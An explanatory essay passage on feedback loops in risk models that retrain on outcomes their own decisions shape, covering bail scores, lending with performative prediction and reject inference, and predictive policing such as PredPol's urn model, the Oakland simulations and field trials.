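Differences between judges don't help with people whom every judge would detain. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using that agreement as evidence. Their method first uses a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. It then finds the cases where the chance of observing an outcome is very low, below 5% in their experiment, and fills in the outcome that the human decision implies. In bail, this would mean recording "would have missed a hearing" for people whom judges almost always jail. A risk model then trains on both the filled-in and the real outcomes.

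The researchers tested the method on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years, which was known only for investigated calls. On the real data, the method did not change overall performance, probably because there were few kinds of call that staff consistently rejected. It helped a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those outcomes so that consistent rejections were always right.

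In real decisions, experts may agree because they share a mistake. If every judge wrongly believed that people without a fixed address would flee, the method would add these people's supposed missed hearings to the dataset as facts. The next model would then predict what the judges already believed, and they might take its predictions as confirmation. This would be an extreme case of self-confirming data, because nobody would have observed the outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that agreement may reflect shared errors or biases, and that the observed data alone can't show whether it does.

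That later paper also offers a more cautious option, in which the model gives no recommendation when experts consistently agree. Otherwise, the paper says, experts might treat the recommendation as outside validation of what they already thought, a concern that applies directly to collection loops. Withholding the recommendation avoids this but leaves the experts' belief untested.

The case for learning from experts is stronger when the recorded outcome is too narrow. Hotline staff may rightly want to investigate a family that needs help, even if nobody will remove the child. The 2021 paper found that a model trained on removals missed some calls that staff consistently treated as high risk. Adding the experts' judgments made the model more precise on those calls. A bail court has less need for this help, since a missed hearing is close to what the judge is trying to predict.

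### When the score helps decide who goes free

In New York, a score was already part of the process that produced the data. During the years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a telephone, a local address and a full-time occupation. If the checklist overstated the risk of people without telephones and judges followed it, fewer of those people went free and fewer of their outcomes were recorded. The records used to train any model would then contain less evidence of the mistake. By 2018, over 600 jurisdictions had expressed interest in another scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, according to *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020).

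Suppose judges follow a score strictly and jail anyone whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is above 30%. Two groups of defendants each have a true risk of 20%, but the model puts one group at 10% and the other at 40%. Judges release the first group, a fifth of them miss hearings, and retraining raises their score to the correct 20%. Judges jail the second group, so there is no data on whether they would have missed hearings. If retraining keeps the old estimate where there is no new data, the second group's score will stay at 40%, double its true risk, indefinitely.

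Courts release people with low risk scores and see outcomes only for them, so the model's overestimates of risk go uncorrected. This is the reverse of the satellite example, where the model's underestimates went uncorrected because analysts photographed the sites with high scores.

If judges sometimes overrule the score, the data will include a few outcomes from the second group. But those outcomes will come from people who made a good impression on the judge, and if that impression was informative, the recorded rate will be too low for the group as a whole. The model might then go from overestimating the group's risk to underestimating it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to a model, retraining it only on accepted cases can leave it as far as its range of settings allows from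 the model that complete data would produce. Lenders who retrain on approved borrowers face the same problem.

A widely used score could also weaken the methods for detecting its errors. Contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others, and those differences would shrink if all judges followed one score. Methods that learn from consistency among experts could also treat agreement produced by the score as shared expertise. These effects are hypothetical. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, also warn of reinforcing feedback loops in systems trained on past bail decisions. However, the New York studies used past decisions and did not follow a tool through repeated retraining.

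A randomised trial can separate some of the score's influence from the judge's. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment that randomly determined whether the judge received the tool's recommendation for each defendant. Researchers can therefore compare judges alone with judges who had the tool, and they have a set of cases that the current recommendation did not influence. The trial did not randomise release, so outcomes are missing for the people judges detained, with or without the tool.

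## Lending: retraining on the borrowers a model approved

A lender has the same gap in its records as a bail court, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the gap at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 accepted applications, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. The company historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the random sample was typical, 73% to 84% of the applications it refused would have gone bad. A model trained only on accepted loans therefore learns from borrowers who are much safer than applicants overall.

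Bail records mislead partly because judges act on information that isn't in the file. Some lenders don't have that problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines an online platform where software makes every approval and pricing decision. But the software treats identical files the same way, so at any one time the lender has outcomes only for the kinds of files it approves and has to extrapolate to the kinds it rejects.

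Lenders also retrain their models, and the loans in the new data depend on the old model. The theory of performative prediction describes what happens over many rounds of retraining. The theory is easiest to follow if the lender at first approves everyone and uses the model only to set interest rates.

### Data that depend on the model

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it gives to income. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases the lender meets when it uses model θ, which is how often each combination of file and outcome occurs. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same whichever model the lender chooses.

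There are several reasons why it might not be. One is the effect of higher interest on default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out another: customers may change their payment patterns to get a better score, so the patterns the model learned from older customers stop holding. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a third effect, in which high rates put off safer borrowers more than risky ones, so the people who still want loans are riskier on average.

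A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a single case z. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model θ that this rule returns unchanged. An optimal point is the model with the lowest average loss on the data it produces, so finding it means evaluating each model on different data.

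Suppose a group of borrowers have identical files, and the model's only output is a predicted default rate, θ. The lender charges more when θ is higher. At the lowest interest rate 10% of the group default, and each extra percentage point of predicted default adds half a point of actual default:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × θ

If the lender starts by predicting that 10% of borrowers will default, 15% do. It retrains and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. The next predictions are 17.5% and 18.75%, and later ones approach 20%. At 20%, the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining changes nothing and the model looks perfectly accurate.

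The optimal point differs from the stable point. Let the loss be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. At the stable point the average loss is 0.16. If the lender predicts 0% for everyone and so charges the lowest rate, 10% default and the average loss is 0.10, the lowest any prediction can achieve here. Predicting 0% is wrong about one borrower in ten, but the low rate makes defaults rarer and so makes outcomes easier to predict. A lender that keeps retraining won't stay at the optimal point, because it will see 10% of borrowers default and raise its prediction to 10%.

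Optimal here means only that prediction errors are small, so the lender would need a different loss function to account for its profits or its borrowers' welfare. Optimality is also harder to confirm than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the lender can check stability by deploying one model and retraining on the resulting data, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

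### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d. The difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that someone would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other.
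- β is how strongly the loss function responds to the data. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting, so the best setting is hard to shift.

The ratio εβ/γ comes from tracing one change to the model through a round of retraining. If the lender moves the model by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, so the best model for the new data is at most εβ/γ away from the best model for the old data. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round changes the model less than the last.

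In the loan example, ε is 0.5, and for squared loss both β and γ are 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The distance from the stable point does halve with each retraining, from 10 percentage points to 5 and then 2.5.

The theorem requires a loss with a minimum curvature everywhere. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has this property if engineers add a penalty on large weights. Neural networks generally don't, although later researchers have proved convergence under weaker conditions. A lender also can't estimate ε from data on a single model, because it has to see how borrowers respond to at least two.

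### Why a stable model can still be a poor one

If the data respond only weakly to the model, stable and optimal points are close together. Perdomo and colleagues showed that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where retraining reliably converges to the worst model available.

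In their example, the data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. The convergence ratio is 0.75, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero. But the loss that the lender actually incurs after deploying θ is

0.5θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

which is highest at zero. If θ can be anything from −10 to 10, the stable model has a loss of 0 and the models at either end have a loss of −25. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal points is no help, since it comes to 15 and the true distance is 10.

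The formula is a mathematical construction and does not describe any real credit market, but it shows that a model can be bad even when retraining no longer changes it. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas approved without learning whether those ideas hold elsewhere.

One proposed method has two stages. The lender first deploys different models and estimates how the data change in response, then uses that estimate to find the model that would have the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces. This provably works efficiently when deploying a model shifts the data by an amount proportional to the model's parameters. In lending, the first stage would mean charging some borrowers rates that the lender expects to be wrong.

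### Separating the borrower's risk from the lender's influence

The convergence theorem gives no guarantee when a model strongly affects its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied that case by splitting the outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part that does. In the unpenalised case, where the lender simply fits the latest data, this is the same arithmetic as in the loan example. Hardt's general rule for retraining with squared loss is

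fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The β in this formula is not the β in the convergence theorem. For lending, the symbols mean:

- fₜ is the predicted default rate for each kind of applicant in round t.
- f\* is the stable signal, the part of default risk that comes from the borrower's own circumstances.
- α is the strength of the stable signal, and is above zero.
- β is the strength of the feedback, or how much the actual default rate rises for each point of predicted default.
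- δ is a penalty, zero or higher, that the lender can add to discourage large predictions.

If retraining converges, its limit is αf\*/(1 + δ − β). With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0, the limit is 2f\*, so an applicant whose own circumstances imply a 10% risk ends up with a predicted risk of 20%.

With β = 1.5 and no penalty, a prediction that starts at 10% rises to 25%, 47.5% and 81%, then passes 100%. A real default rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula stops being realistic at some point before that. Retraining converges only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so this lender needs a penalty δ above 0.5. The table gives results for an applicant with f\* = 10% and α = 1.

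| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Final prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0 | None, because predictions keep rising | None |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 20% |

The penalty stops the runaway by making the model underestimate default risk. Its predictions still rank applicants correctly, since each one is the same multiple of f\*, but that multiple depends on the penalty. A lender with money for 1,000 loans could use the model to choose the 1,000 safest applicants, but couldn't use the raw predictions to set an interest rate or to refuse everyone whose risk is above 15%.

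Even the ranking of applicants by risk can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some than for others. Suppose one applicant has a stable risk of 10% and struggles with higher interest, so β is 0.5. Another has a stable risk of 12% and can absorb the cost, so β is 0.2. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 20% and 15%, and the safer applicant looks riskier. Hardt gives the formula for this case and notes that the result may no longer align with the stable signal.

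Retraining can also converge slowly. Hardt gives the example of a click on a website that depends 10% on an item's quality (α = 0.1) and 90% on how prominently the site displays it (β = 0.9). Retraining settles on quality, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds. The main dataset in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* consists of three-year loans. A lender that waited for such loans to finish before each retraining would need 66 years to complete 22 rounds.

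Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback strength without waiting for convergence. Two rounds of retraining are enough, because the lender can compare the second change in its predictions with the first:

β = (1 + δ) × (fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁) / (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

In the loan example, the first three predictions were 10%, 15% and 17.5%. They rose by 5 points and then 2.5, so β is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The borrowers' own share of the risk is 15% − 0.5 × 10% = 10%, and the stable point is 10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%. A lender could use this calculation to learn how much default its own pricing causes, which it can't learn from a model's accuracy.

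The estimate is reliable only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession adds one point to everyone's risk before the second retraining, the third prediction becomes 18.5%. The lender would then calculate a β of 0.7 and a stable point of about 27%, when the true values are 0.5 and 22%. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails under this kind of drift unless researchers make further assumptions about it. The formula also does not account for sampling noise, which could easily be larger than a small change between rounds.

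### How an approval cut-off breaks the result

Hardt's proof still holds if a model changes who applies, as long as every kind of applicant keeps appearing in the data, even if some become rare. With unlimited data, the best prediction for each file depends only on outcomes for people with that file, not on how many of them there are.

An approval cut-off violates this assumption because it removes some kinds of applicant from the outcome data entirely. Suppose the lender in the loan example refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 16%. It predicts 10% for the group, lends to them, and sees 15% default. It retrains, predicts 15%, lends to them at a higher interest rate, and sees 17.5% default. When it retrains again, the prediction rises above the cut-off and the lender stops lending to the group. Their default rate at the lowest interest rate is still 10%, but the lender can't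 observe this because it makes no new loans to them.

The effect of retraining depends on the kind of model. A model that treats each group separately may stay at 17.5%, as happened with the jailed group in the bail example. A model with only a few weights, such as a logistic regression, will keep changing its predictions for refused applicants as it learns about approved ones, and those changes can make the model worse.

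Valdrighi and colleagues give an extreme example. Each applicant has a single characteristic, x, which is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. Everyone repays. The lender's model has one adjustable weight, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. The model converts the score θx into a predicted chance of repayment and approves anyone with a score of at least zero, which means a chance of at least 50%.

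If the lender had outcomes for everybody, the best weight would be zero. Every applicant would get a score of zero and a 50% predicted chance of repayment, and the lender would approve them all. But if the lender starts with any weight above zero, it approves only people with x = 1. They all repay, so the model fits their data best with the highest possible predictions, and retraining raises the weight θ to its maximum, B. With B = 5, the model gives a 99.3% chance of repayment to people with x = 1 and 0.7% to people with x = −1. The lender refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, but the model appears to be almost never wrong because the lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved.

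Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes, and it appears after only one round of retraining. But the example depends on a very restricted model. It has one weight that can't be negative and no constant term, so it can't represent the fact that everyone repays, even when trained on complete data. The example also doesn't show how often retraining on accepted cases fails this badly.

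### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' method uses the files lenders have on refused applicants. For approved applicants, the model learns from the real outcomes. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, and the model trains on whichever limit gives its prediction the larger loss. If the limits are 30% and 55%, a prediction of 80% is scored as if the true chance were 30%, and a prediction of 10% as if it were 55%. In practice, the formula replaces the larger of the two losses with a smooth function slightly above it, which preserves the curvature the proofs need.

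If the lender knows nothing about refused applicants, the limits on their chance of repayment are 0% and 100%. The lender can narrow these limits by assuming that people with similar files have similar chances of repayment. Suppose the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between files. If approved applicants with a certain file repay 60% of the time, a refused applicant two units away must have a chance between 30% and 90%. If the same person is one unit away from another approved group who repay 40% of the time, their chance must also be between 25% and 55%. Together, the limits are 30% and 55%. As the lender approves a wider range of people over the years, the limits can become narrower.

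Valdrighi and colleagues proved that worst-case retraining stays near the stable point that the lender would reach with complete outcomes. Let η be the convergence ratio from the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, and let κ be the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make in a single round. In the long run, the distance from the stable point is at most

κ / (1 − η)

For logistic regression, κ is at most R/γ times the average gap between the limits, counting approved applicants as having no gap. R is the largest possible size of a file when written as a list of numbers, and γ is again the curvature of the loss. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of applicants, the limits for them are 10 percentage points apart, and R/γ is 1. Then κ is at most 0.04, and the final distance is at most 0.08 if η is 0.5 and at most 0.4 if η is 0.9. The bound grows with η because errors from earlier rounds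 fade more slowly when borrowers respond more strongly to the model.

This bound guarantees only that retraining will stay within a certain distance of a stable point, not that it will settle down. The stable point may itself be a poor model, and even a small distance can leave people without loans. In the two-value example, with limits of 0% and 100%, the worst-case method chooses a weight of about 0.1 instead of B. This is close to the right answer of zero, but people with x = −1 now get a predicted chance of about 47%, and the lender still refuses all of them.

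### The simulated lending experiments

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on FICO scores, which American lenders use to rate borrowers. In each of 400 rounds, a lender received 100,000 applications and approved people with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 50%. Afterwards, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. The changes were largest for people with a high predicted chance of repayment. The lender incurred a penalty if average scores differed between Black and white applicants.

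Worst-case retraining came closest to the stable point that a lender with complete outcomes would reach, and had about the same prediction error as that lender. The average gap between the limits for refused applicants fell to 8 percentage points. Adding accepted loans from earlier rounds to the latest ones made almost no difference, probably because similar people were missing each time. A standard correction that gives extra weight to unlikely approvals failed badly because it requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan, and a strict cut-off gives many applicants no chance.

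Some results suggest that distance from the stable point is a poor guide to performance. When borrowers' scores responded more strongly to the model, a rival method that repeatedly guesses the missing outcomes ended further from the stable point than the lender with complete data, but had about the same prediction error. Setting L 50% too high or too low also left the prediction error unchanged to three decimal places. Setting it too low even brought the model closer to the stable point, although the mathematical guarantee may no longer hold in that case.

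The main experiments assumed that the lender knew L. The lender can't estimate L from accepted loans alone, because two populations might look identical above the cut-off and quite different below it. It needs either expert knowledge or some loans to people it would normally refuse. From 2,000 randomly approved applicants, the researchers estimated L at 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15. That estimate raised the prediction error by only 0.001 but moved the model noticeably further from the stable point.

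These experiments used no real borrowers, and the rule for updating credit scores was simple and smooth. Real people usually learn whether they got the loan but not their exact score, so their circumstances may change abruptly at the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues note that such a jump can break the assumption that similar models produce similar data.

### What happens with a lender's own records

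Kozodoi and colleagues simulated repeated retraining because Monedo's data lack the outcomes of refused applications. They used 500 batches of applicants from a population that never changed. After each batch, the lender added the accepted loans to its records and retrained the model. About 1.4% of the loans the model would approve appeared to go bad when measured on those records, but the true figure in a representative sample of applicants was about 21%.

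The model improved as the records grew, although the two-value example might suggest that it would get steadily worse. It still performed worse than a model trained on everybody's outcomes. On average, the share of its approved loans that went bad was about 6 percentage points higher. The gap was larger when the lender accepted a smaller share of applicants.

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which adds guesses about how refused applicants would have behaved to the training data. The guesses often come from the model that refused the applicants, so the added data could just confirm that model's own predictions. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several versions of reject inference on Monedo's random sample by measuring the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked as safest.

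| How the lender treats refused applicants in training | Bad loans among those it would approve |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Assume that all of them would go bad | 31.4% |
| Label them with the model's own predictions | 24.6% |
| Label only selected ones, using a simpler second model | 22.1% |

Assuming that every refusal was correct did the most harm, and letting the model label everyone it had refused was slightly worse than ignoring them. The best method left out refused applicants who were very unlike the accepted ones, because guesses about them were least reliable, and those so similar that they added little. Even so, it prevented fewer than two bad loans per hundred approved. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential.

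The researchers had more success estimating how well a model would perform. Their method randomly assigns each refused applicant repayment or default, using the chance of default implied by an earlier score, and averages the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in estimating the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The earlier score may be wrong about the people it excluded, but in simulations the method gave better estimates than ignoring those people did, even when the researchers badly distorted the score. Monedo could check the result on real applicants only because it had lent to some of them at random.

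## Predictive policing: records made where police were sent

A lender gets no repayment record for a loan it refuses, but police hear about crime in streets they never patrol, because residents call them. Police also find crimes themselves, but only where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call the first kind reported incidents and the second discovered incidents. Police mostly learn of burglary and car theft from victims, and of drug possession and traffic offences by seeing them.

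A forecast that sends patrols to a street directly affects how many crimes police discover there, so it matters what share of crime records comes from police rather than the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police hear of, and police at the scene report about 6%. Those are averages over all crimes, and the shares would be very different in the data for a system that learned from drug offences.

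### From past incidents to a patrol map

PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold one of the first and best-known forecasting systems in the United States. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, explains how it works. The software divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and scores each box for every shift, using only the type, time and place of past incidents. The score for a box at time t is

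λ(t) = μ + the sum, over past incidents i in the box, of θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- μ is the box's background rate of incidents.
- tᵢ is the time of a past incident.
- θ is the number of further incidents expected to follow from each one.
- ω is how quickly that effect fades.

The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary there raises the score to 0.05 at once. It falls to about 0.035 after a week and is almost back to 0.02 after a month.

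The software then ranks the boxes and gives officers a map of the highest-ranked ones. In the city that Jabri studied, there were 24 of these per district. Officers visited them between calls, and PredPol suggested spending about six minutes an hour there.

The formula has no term for search effort. A box's score goes up if a patrol finds an offence of a type that the department includes in the data, but a visit that finds nothing is not entered. Old boosts fade during an hour without an incident, but they fade by the same amount whether or not an officer was watching the street.

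### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced this process to a mathematical model with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of each colour stands for the system's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. The officer visits A if the ball was red and B if it was black.
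3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate in that area.
4. After a discovery, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The model's assumptions are favorable to the police, since the officer never invents or overlooks crimes and finds them at the true rate in both areas.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls in the urn has no tendency to move towards one half, because the chance that the next ball is red equals the current share of red balls. The share eventually settles, but where it settles depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. With six red balls and four black at the start, the final share of red averages 60%, but in roughly a third of runs it ends up below 45% or above 75%. With one of each, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An officer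 who chose where to go by tossing a fair coin each morning would discover about as many crimes in A as in B and could see that the areas were alike.

Unequal rates give a more extreme result. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of black balls is certain to approach 100%, whatever the urn contained at the start. Each black ball is slightly more likely than each red one to lead to another of its own colour, and this advantage compounds.

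Sending every patrol to B is reasonable if the aim is to discover as many crimes as possible, because B has the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues instead aim to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4%. Under either aim, the urn gives a wrong estimate of crime, because anyone who read it as a survey would conclude that A had almost none.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long this takes, and with rates as close as 10% and 11%, it would practically never happen. If the urn starts with equal numbers of both colours, large enough for luck to average out, black reaches 90% only when there are about 3.5 billion times as many red balls as at the start. If B's rate were double A's, nine times as many would be enough. Real systems reach that point faster than the plain urn because they discard old records, so each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues imitated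 this in simulations by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

### Correcting for where the officer went

The proposed correction changes only the last step. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The chance that a discovery in one area is recorded therefore equals the chance that the officer would have gone to the other area.

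Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer goes to A on 90% of days and to B on the rest. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of the discoveries in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves about 9 in each area. If the crime rates differ, the correction leaves records in proportion to the true rates, and the urn settles on the correct proportions.

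In this example the officer throws away 82 of 100 true records. A department could instead keep them all and give each record less weight the more often police visit the place. Survey statisticians and tax auditors use the same method. Both approaches require every area to have some chance of a visit, because neither can correct for records that were never made. When Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, they chose each day's area by a weighted random draw. PredPol's own maps showed officers a fixed number of the highest-ranked boxes, so the correction would have had to rely on whatever patrols officers made elsewhere.

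### Why residents' reports weaken the loop

Calls from residents arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. To add them to the urn, let w be the weight on discovered crimes and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, and let a and b be the true crime rates in A and B. Suppose that residents report crime in proportion to those rates. If x is the share of patrols that go to B, the records from B build up at a rate of

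(1 − w)b + wbx

and the records from A at a rate of

(1 − w)a + wa(1 − x)

The urn settles where B's share of the new records equals x. The table shows the results for two pairs of crime rates.

| Weight on discovered crimes | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 6% | 52.5% | 67.1% |
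| 0% (the true share of crime) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

Giving even a small weight to residents' reports keeps the urn model from converging on one area. Some error remains as long as discovered crimes count and the areas differ, and Ensign and colleagues note that forecasts are useful precisely when areas differ. They found that a simulated version of PredPol remained prone to the loop even when it received many reported incidents. Their correction for records that mix reported and discovered crimes filters the discovered crimes and gives full weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit.

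If police discover only a few per cent of the crimes in the data, the remaining error in the urn model is tiny. This is why much of the debate about predictive policing has been over which records the real systems used.

### The Oakland simulations and the vendors' reply

The best-known evidence for the loop is a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Lum summarised in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They ran 2010 records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, through the algorithm that PredPol's developers had published. They also used health survey data to estimate where drug users lived.

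According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other places. The survey data, however, implied that drug use was spread across the city. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find additional crime in the places they targeted, the algorithm recommended those places more and more strongly.

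HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the simulation against the objection that nobody knows where drug crimes really happen. It argues that the loop appears even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, and even if the starting records are representative. That is correct, but the loop depends on the assumption that targeted patrols add to recorded crime.

Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data in their urn model. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609, with an area they picked at random, which had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The first area therefore had 87 times the records but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use. When the model was updated only with crimes that police discovered, it came to send every patrol to the first area, although a share proportional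 to estimated drug use would have been 61%.

The companies replied that these simulations didn't test the products they sold, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol said that it used no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said that it forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. Supporters also objected that patrols in the simulations found more crime, when patrols are meant to deter it.

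The reply about data is a strong answer to the Oakland results, which show what would happen if a department fed drug records into such a system. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigated PredPol, also notes that Lum and Isaac did not study any predictions the company had delivered. But the reply depends on which crime types each department chooses and on victims' reports being a fair guide to crime.

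### What happened when police used the maps

The Los Angeles Police Department ran a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

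*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, and total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, though, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days.

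In a system that learned from arrests, those extra arrests would have counted as evidence that it had picked the right boxes. Brantingham and colleagues argued that the boxes had more arrests only because they had more crime, and checked this by dividing arrests by recorded crimes.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
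| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |

The only statistically significant difference was a decrease in Foothill. Dividing arrests by crimes is the right kind of calculation because it turns a count into a rate, but the number of recorded crimes may depend on the patrols. If officers in a box discover drug offences and log them as crimes, arrests and crimes both rise and the ratio can stay the same.

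The trial is weaker evidence about the loop than about racial bias in arrests. Officers followed targeted maps on every day of the trial, so it compared an algorithm with an analyst, who may well have had the same blind spots. Brantingham and colleagues did not examine whether the forecasts drifted over the months. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests in the city were biased to begin with. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* reports that several of the researchers who wrote the earlier paper on the trial's crime results had a financial stake in PredPol.

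In a Pittsburgh trial, patrols discovered hardly any crime. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made four arrests in 20,000 visits to predicted hot spots, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. Neither result looks much like the urn model, in which patrols keep finding new crimes and adding them to the record.

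Jabri's study provides the most direct evidence on the direction of feedback. In November 2019, a large US police department added home and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose its boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had seen with similar boxes they would have seen without the change.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes when officers saw the map, while recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. The direction of the feedback would therefore depend on the crimes used to train the system. If it were trained on robberies, sending police to a box would reduce the number recorded there, which would lower the box's score and move patrols elsewhere. Training on traffic offences would have the opposite effect, because police would record more offences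 where they patrolled and the system would send them back. This department's forecasts used crimes such as robbery, assault and vehicle theft, so the measured feedback worked against a runaway loop. Jabri also found that racial disparities in arrests widened in the boxes, which shows that a system can do harm even without a runaway loop.

No published study has shown that a deployed policing system developed the runaway feedback that the urn model predicts, but that isn't strong evidence that none did. A proper test would need several years of a system's forecasts, a log of patrol time in each box, and incident records that show whether a resident or an officer found the crime. The Markup attributes the shortage of independent reviews to the companies' failure to release their raw data publicly. Researchers still rely heavily on simulation, and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness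 and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, acknowledges that it leaves out any effect of police presence on crime.

### When some victims don't call

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether victims' reports are as neutral as the vendors implied. They used a survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of those victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

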